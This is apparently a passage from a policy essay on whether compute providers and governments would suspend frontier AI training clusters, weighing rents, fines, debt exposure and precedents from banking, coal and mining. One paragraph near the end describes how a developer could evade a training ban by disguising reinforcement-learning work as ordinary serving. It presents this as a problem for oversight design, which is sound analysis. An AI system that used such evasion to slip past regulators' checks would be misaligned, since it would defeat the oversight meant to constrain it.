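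American export law has a much higher limit. Its maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction, which could reach $60bn if a court counted $30bn of chips as one transaction. Actual penalties have been far lower. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300m for selling more than $1.1bn of drives to Huawei without a licence. Its two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei when the rules changed, and Seagate took over their share of the business. Huawei accounted for roughly a tenth of Seagate's sales, so a supplier can keep serving a customer it should have refused even without depending on it heavily.

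The calculation probably overstates the risk of open defiance, since it leaves out prison, lost government contracts and damage to reputation. It is more relevant to cases where a provider can claim it misunderstood an order or did not know about a violation.

### If the rent stays due

The incentive reverses if the contract requires the developer to keep paying during a suspension. The provider would lose no rent and, under the earlier assumptions about power, would save about $110m on electricity over the 90 days. It would comply even without a fine, provided that the developer stayed in business.

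A clause requiring the developer to keep paying rent during a suspension would move the cost to the developer, whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. In the illustrative case, the developer gets $3.5bn of value from the cluster in 90 days. A suspension of that length would cost it the full $3.5bn if it still had to pay rent, compared with a net $1bn if rent stopped, so the clause would give it a stronger reason to obey the rule.

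Some standard cloud terms already work roughly like this. Amazon's customer agreement lets Amazon suspend a customer whose use may be unlawful, and the customer remains responsible for charges during the suspension. But customers on ordinary terms mostly pay for what they use, so a suspended customer may owe little. Developers negotiate their largest contracts separately, and the public versions of those contracts leave unclear what happens when a government orders a stop.

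An ordinary take-or-pay clause might not keep the rent due during a shutdown, because the developer could argue that a provider that has switched off the chips is not offering any capacity. A clear clause would keep the rent due when the developer's own conduct led to the shutdown order, and might excuse payment when the provider is at fault or a court later cancels the order.

Extending the contract by the length of the suspension would protect the provider less, because it could otherwise have rented the cluster to someone else for the three added months. The extension would be worth only about $740m if the market rent had fallen to $7bn by then, and nothing if the rent had stayed at $10bn.

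Continued rent cannot protect a provider from a developer that runs out of money, as the last row of the table shows. It may even make the developer more likely to fail, because the developer must pay $2.5bn for chips that are earning nothing. Prepayment would help protect the provider.

A developer with a strong bargaining position would probably refuse such a clause or demand a lower rent in return. A government could make the clause compulsory for large clusters. That would also prevent developers from choosing the provider with the most lenient terms.

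### Banks and other gatekeepers

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where governments have for decades relied on private companies to report their own clients. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury without telling the client, and the law protects them from lawsuits over these reports. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of them in fiscal 2023.

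Secrecy makes reporting less risky, because a client that doesn't know about a report cannot retaliate. It would protect a compute provider less well, because a developer with only two or three large providers could easily guess which one had reported it, especially if the report described a particular training run.

Banks have sometimes protected valuable clients, but dependence is a poor explanation for JPMorgan Chase's delay in reporting its suspicions about Bernard Madoff to US authorities. The bank held the main account of Madoff's fraudulent investment firm for about two decades, but it was large enough to survive without his business. In October 2008 it told British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true, and it withdrew much of its own money from funds that invested with him. It did not report its suspicions in the United States until after his arrest that December.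 The relevant information seems to have been spread across different departments. In 2014 the bank agreed to forfeit $1.7bn in a settlement with prosecutors.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch was closer to a dependent provider. It earned much of its profit from non-resident customers, many of them in Russia, and about €200bn of their money flowed through it between 2007 and 2015. An employee warned managers in 2013, but the bank took about two more years to close the non-resident business. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2bn. However, the branch relied on a group of customers rather than a single one, and closing their accounts did not leave it with billions of dollars of idle equipment.

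Famous scandals are a biased sample, because when a bank properly reports a large client, the report is secret. Other professions offer more systematic evidence. In a 2001 study of local offices of the five largest American audit firms, Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found no sign that auditors were more lenient towards clients that brought in more of an office's income. If anything, auditors were stricter with them, which Reynolds and Francis suggested was because large clients carried a greater risk of lawsuits and damage to reputation. But Matthias Efing and Harald Hau found in 2015 that credit rating agencies gave better ratings to the complex debt of issuers that brought them more business.

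Auditors had more to fear from lawsuits than rating agencies did, which may explain the difference. If so, the expected penalty affects a gatekeeper's behaviour at least as much as dependence does. That agrees with the compliance calculation, although neither study tested it directly.

Very high fines can make reporting less useful. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a model of money-laundering rules that banks facing large penalties for missed reports will report almost everything, which makes it harder for the authorities to find the reports that matter. This is less dangerous for frontier AI because few companies rent clusters of this size. As Heim and colleagues point out, there are also far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than there are banks.

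### Cases so far

There is no widely reported case of a compute provider suspending a leading AI developer for breaking a safety rule. The closest examples involve other customers or other kinds of rule.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, a large customer, after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, without a government order. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, which shows that a provider can restrict part of a customer's work. But Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists, not from its own monitoring, and the customer contributed only a small share of its income.

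Earlier that year, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy within days of EU sanctions against it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after suspending it. Microsoft seems to have enforced the sanctions more widely than the law required, as one would expect when the customer is small and the possible penalty is large.

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so a literal reading would have deprived Anthropic of most of its computing power. The formal measure that followed was narrower, and all three companies continued to work with Anthropic. They had large contracts to protect, and Amazon and Google also had sizeable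 stakes in Anthropic. But they may only have been following the law, so their behaviour is weak evidence that dependent providers resist enforcement.

The new American export rule will be a better test of whether dependent providers enforce rules on their customers. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those that continue without one may face future export restrictions, which could prevent them from buying new American chips. For a provider with many customers, that would cost far more than losing one Chinese tenant. A provider that had built its only site for a Chinese developer would have less reason to comply, because it could keep renting out its existing chips until they were obsolete.

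## Whether governments would idle clusters that cannot be moved

Penalties for providers achieve nothing if the government never orders a cluster to be idled. A government might hold back because tax revenue, jobs and a great deal of debt depend on the cluster. It might also feel free to act, because the owner of a finished campus can't move it to a friendlier country. Other industries offer evidence for both arguments.

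### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments often turned against mining companies they had once courted. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is built, the company will keep it open as long as sales cover the running costs, so the government can raise taxes or add conditions that the company would have refused at the start. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and it amounts to a hold-up by the state.

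A training cluster earns far more than it costs to run. In the illustrative case, a cluster that rents for $10bn a year uses about $440m of electricity. If the cluster could not be moved, its owner would keep it running even if new taxes or rules took most of the rent. But the owner could ship the hardware, which makes up about two-thirds of the capital cost, to another building with enough power, so the government has secure leverage over only the remaining third.

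Governments have used their power over assets that cannot be moved. Chile nationalised its large copper mines in 1971 and deducted what it considered excess profits from the compensation. Spain attracted many solar farms with generous guaranteed prices, then cut those prices from 2010. The farms kept running because they had no fuel to buy, but dozens of investors took Spain to arbitration.

Chile wanted the income from copper and Spain wanted cheaper electricity, so neither government wanted production to stop. A government that suspends a training run, by contrast, collects nothing from it. These cases are therefore better evidence that governments will impose conditions on finished clusters than that they will idle them.

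Germany's treatment of its nuclear plants is a closer precedent. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to stay shut for three months, and none of them ever restarted. Courts later found the order against one operator unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4bn in compensation for the wider phase-out. A rich democracy can evidently idle expensive, immobile assets for safety. But Germany did so after an accident that frightened voters, and other power plants could make up most of the lost electricity.

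The bargain may also change less in AI than in mining. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that, unlike mining companies, foreign manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power over time, partly because host countries still needed their newer technology. A cluster's owner has to replace its chips after perhaps five years, and each time it can choose where to put the new ones.

### Why a government might hesitate

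Governments might be reluctant to idle a cluster because the rent on it pays the interest on a long chain of loans. If a suspension stopped the rent, losses could reach banks and pension funds, and investors might stop paying for new sites. Voters would blame the government for the damage. Developers who expect the government to avoid suspensions for this reason will take its rules less seriously.

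The largest American banks have close to $1tn of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing AI computing, according to a November 2026 Federal Reserve report covered in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Companies had issued more than $680bn of debt for AI computing by October, compared with $130bn in all of 2023, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), which draws on the same report. This borrowing made up about 31% of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. Chip makers often guarantee the chips' value as collateral, so they too would lose money if seized chips fell in value.

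Much of the risk lies in commitments that companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven companies have about $3tn of these commitments for AI. Their leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than their borrowing.

Economic growth also depends on the spending. Peck says AI investment drives much of US growth, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says it helped the world economy withstand large tariff rises. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England thinks the boom supports global growth but that the scale of its financing makes the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing,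 in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

According to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*, the International Monetary Fund judged in April that if war in the Middle East slowed AI investment, the overall effect on financial stability would be modest. It expected companies that relied on circular financing to suffer.

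These figures describe the whole industry, while most safety orders would apply to one developer. A 90-day suspension of the illustrative cluster would stop about $2.5bn of rent, or 0.25% of the banks' exposure. Dependence therefore protects the industry from a general halt much better than it protects a single company from a suspension. The exception would be a suspension that led investors to expect others. Oracle's notice in New Mexico briefly raised borrowing costs for other data centres, although it did not stop any payments.

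Prosecutors have treated a company more leniently because its failure might harm others. In 2012 the US Justice Department filed criminal charges against the bank HSBC over failures to stop money laundering, but it deferred the prosecution as part of a $1.9bn settlement. A congressional report later found that the department's leaders, concerned about the financial system, had overruled staff who wanted to prosecute. HSBC still had to pay the settlement and accept an outside monitor.

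Companies can also encourage such concern deliberately. Theodore Moran described in 1973 how Kennecott, the American owner of a Chilean copper mine, financed an expansion with money from the US government, foreign banks and future customers, so that Chile would have to face all of them if it seized the mine. Chile nationalised the mine anyway, although it agreed to repay a loan from Kennecott. AI companies borrow from many lenders for ordinary reasons, but doing so gives them some of the same protection.

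Local governments have a different stake. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centres supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in one county. Much of that money comes from a tax on the value of the computers, which their owners owe whether or not the machines are running. The county would therefore lose little revenue from a temporary suspension, but a lot if the chips were moved elsewhere. Jobs matter most during construction, when a campus may employ thousands of people, far more than it needs once finished.

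### Coal contracts after the Clean Air Act Amendments

American coal plants show what happens when a government changes the rules for companies that already depend on each other because of specialised assets. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade permits to emit it. The limits applied to about 263 boilers from 1995 and to almost all coal-fired plants from 2000. High-sulphur coal lost value, so contracts that let mines deliver it became worse deals for the plants.

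In *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, Lea Kosnik and Ian Lange studied 273 contracts that predated the law and were still running in 1995. Plants in the 1995 group were more likely to renegotiate when their contracts allowed more sulphur. This pattern did not appear between 1984 and 1986, when sulphur rules were stable, which suggests that the law caused it. Larger contracts and those with more years left were also more likely to be renegotiated.

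Neither the mines nor the plants clearly gained from renegotiation. Renegotiated prices seemed to rise for western mines, which sold low-sulphur coal, and fall for high-sulphur mines in the Interior, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Kosnik and Lange suspect that some companies had an unwritten understanding that mines would keep sending low-sulphur coal to plants that already paid well for it. A direct test of this was inconclusive. They found little sign that either side was stuck with its old contract.

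Heavy reliance on one partner made no clear difference to whether a contract changed. Kosnik and Lange suggest that their measures may be poor, or that the owners of mines and plants had already recovered their investments. The second explanation is weak, because a quasi-rent does not depend on whether the owner has recovered the investment.

Kacker found that where the law made investments less specific, companies' new contracts became shorter and more often had fixed prices. These changes fit together because a fixed price has less time to drift from the market price in a short contract. If AI rules encouraged clusters that could switch easily between customers and uses, contracts for them might change in the same way.

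The coal evidence supports only the modest claim that companies with specific assets, including those in AI, can adapt to new rules if they have enough time and several ways to comply. A coal plant could comply without closing by buying permits, cleaning its exhaust gases or burning different coal. It also had about five years' notice, during which 177 other contracts in the data expired. A government worried about a model already in training could not wait that long. The records also contain little information about the size of the contract changes. In a random sample of 30 renegotiated contracts, five showed no change in any recorded term.

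### The power to block and the waiting period

The AI proposals of late 2026 differ greatly in how much they would require of a government that depends on the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that slows AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

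Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, with a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary decisions. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of measuring such risks is immature. Such disputes would give a reluctant government an easy reason to wait.

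The plan's waiting period requires less judgement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

The developer can use the chips for other work during the wait, so none need to stand idle. This keeps the cost of the rule low but also limits the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that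 can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's modelling.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, combined with an international agreement.

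### The court test in Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's leaked bill would make it harder for a government to act. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1bn of damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

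The court must also consider the harm from blocking the model, which could be large. At the extra $1bn a month in the earlier example, a three-month block on a new model would cost its developer about $3bn. A judge who compared only the sums of money could allow a model that was certain to cause $2bn of damage. Judges can consider more than money, especially when lives are at stake, but the test still gives a developer reason to present evidence of how much depends on its model.

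Federal judges serve for life and do not answer to voters for a weak economy, so they may be more willing than ministers to rule against an important company. But a judge can rule only if the Commerce Department brings a case, and the department's job includes promoting American business.

The draft also bars every other agency or official from suspending a model. In New Mexico, the state land commissioner could hold up a pipeline that a federal agency had approved, because several authorities had a say. If two agencies each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a real danger, the chance that at least one acted would be 75%, compared with 50% for a single agency. Hashim argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it was without any new law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

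### Whether the chips would stand idle

A developer that could not train a model would probably use the cluster to run existing ones, as Anthropic did with most of the capacity it took over at Colossus. Suppose the illustrative cluster would then be worth $12bn a year to its developer (an invented figure) instead of $14bn. Blocking a training run for 90 days would cost the developer about $500m, and the provider would still collect its rent. Shutting down the whole cluster for 90 days would destroy about $3.5bn of value.

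The calculation changes if every developer has to stop training at once. Suppose 20 gigawatts of chips rent for $10bn a year per gigawatt, and that 12 gigawatts serve users while the other 8 are used for training. Suppose also that users would take 1% more capacity for each 1% fall in price. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt costs about $8.5bn a year to own and run.

| Capacity that switches from training to serving users, gigawatts | New yearly rent per gigawatt, $bn | Owner's yearly surplus or shortfall per gigawatt, $bn |
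|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 | −2.5 |

Even in the last row, the chips would keep running, because $6bn is far more than their electricity would cost. But if all 20 gigawatts rented at the new price, the industry would fall $50bn a year short of its costs. Under long contracts at fixed rents, developers would bear most of this loss at first, and providers and lenders would bear more of it as contracts ended or developers failed. A government that halted training everywhere could therefore cause a financial crisis even if every cluster kept running.

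Easy redeployment also helps a developer get around a ban on training. A provider sees little difference between generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning and answering users. A developer could report the work as ordinary service and update the model's parameters on a much smaller group of chips elsewhere. An existing model can also write training data for its successor. A provider that measures only chip use would struggle to notice any of this, so someone would have to inspect the developer's records. Amodei's plan includes independent evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees and could check much more easily than a provider.

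### Building abroad and the states without clusters

The cheapest way for owners to escape a rule is to build their next campus in another country. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a country hosts half of the world's AI computing power and that the world total doubles every year. If a strict rule sent all new construction abroad, the country's share would fall to a quarter after one year and an eighth after two. It would still control its existing clusters, but they would become less and less important.

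A developer's threat to move abroad is weaker against the United States than against most countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so an order that binds the developer applies wherever they rent chips. They could much more easily avoid a rule that covered only data centres, by renting elsewhere. The American government can also restrict chip exports.

A developer can also spread one training run over several countries, with some loss of efficiency. If one of two equal sites had to stop for 90 days, the other could still complete half of the 90 days' work, so the run would finish 45 days late instead of 90. With four equal sites, the delay would be about 22 days. A government can reduce this problem by limiting the developer's total computing power instead of the power at each site, but it would need information from abroad to check that total.

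Most governments have no large clusters to regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted 101 locations in 30 countries where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered Nvidia's AI chips in October 2023. China had 27 of these locations and the United States had 22. Only nine locations, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training.

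Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host older chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud AI chips. A government in the Compute South could regulate how companies run models on its territory, but it has little influence over how they train them.

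The census is old and counts locations, not chips. It also leaves out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Colossus. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought American sites had more chips of each type than sites elsewhere, so counting chips would probably have increased the American lead.

A small country that attracted one campus would still be in a weaker bargaining position than the developer. Suppose the campus pays 5% of the government's revenue but supplies only 2% of the developer's computing power. A shutdown would hurt the government more, and the developer would know it. The United States is in the opposite position with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it hosts much of their capacity and has jurisdiction over both companies. A small country might do better to act with others, or to regulate developers' access to its customers, as the EU does.

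### Designs that could survive dependence

A rule that restricts what a cluster does is easier to enforce than one that shuts it down. Waiting periods and caps on computing power for AI research both let owners keep earning money from the chips, so lenders and local governments lose little. HSBC's settlement suggests that governments prefer such remedies when they fear wider damage.

The objection is that such limits are hard to verify and may achieve too little. A developer can disguise training as serving users, and the modelling of waiting periods suggests that they produce delays of months rather than years. A government would still need the power to shut down a cluster if a developer ignored the limits, and it would have to pay for that power in some other way.

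Cost-sharing clauses would settle in advance who pays for a shutdown. Under a hypothetical clause, the developer keeps paying 60% of the rent during a suspension, the provider gives up 20%, and a public fund covers the rest. If a 90-day suspension affected $2.5bn of rent, the fund would pay $500m. With a 2% chance of such a suspension each year, the expected combined cost to all three would be $50m a year, or 0.5% of annual rent. Companies and governments can bargain over that sum fairly calmly before construction, when each still has alternatives. If they wait until a shutdown is likely, they would be fighting over the whole $2.5bn.

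But a government that had to pay $500m would have a new reason not to act, and a developer that paid only part of the cost might take more risks. States competing for a campus might also offer to drop the clause, so it would need to apply nationally.

Mining law offers another way to secure the money. Since 1977 American coal companies have had to provide financial assurance, usually a bond, before they start digging, and they get it back only after they restore the land. A developer could likewise post a $2.5bn bond to cover 90 days' rent. At a fee of 3%, again an invented figure, the bond would cost $75m a year. The provider would then receive its rent during a suspension even if the developer went bankrupt, which a contract requiring the developer to keep paying rent cannot guarantee.

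The coal industry also shows how this safeguard can fail. Several states let large companies rely on their own financial strength instead of buying bonds from an insurer. When coal prices collapsed, Alpha, Arch and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with more than $2bn of clean-up obligations backed by little except their own promises. Large AI companies would probably ask for the same exemption, and their promises would be worth least in a general slump. Insurers might also refuse to cover a shutdown that could last much longer than 90 days.

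Public step-in rights would let a government appoint someone to run the cluster while the developer was under an order. Britain uses similar powers to keep trains running when an operator fails, and in April 2025 Parliament passed a law in one day that let the government keep British Steel's blast furnaces burning. An administrator of a training cluster could stop the dangerous work but keep serving approved models to existing customers. Their payments would cover much of the rent, so the government would have less reason to fear giving the order.

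Few governments have staff who could run such a cluster, and the administrator would need access to models worth billions that could be dangerous if misused. Williamson observed that whoever holds a valuable hostage may be tempted to keep it. Similarly, a government that wanted more computing power for its army or intelligence agencies could gain from finding an excuse to intervene. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a court to approve the administrator and forbidding the government to use the capacity itself.
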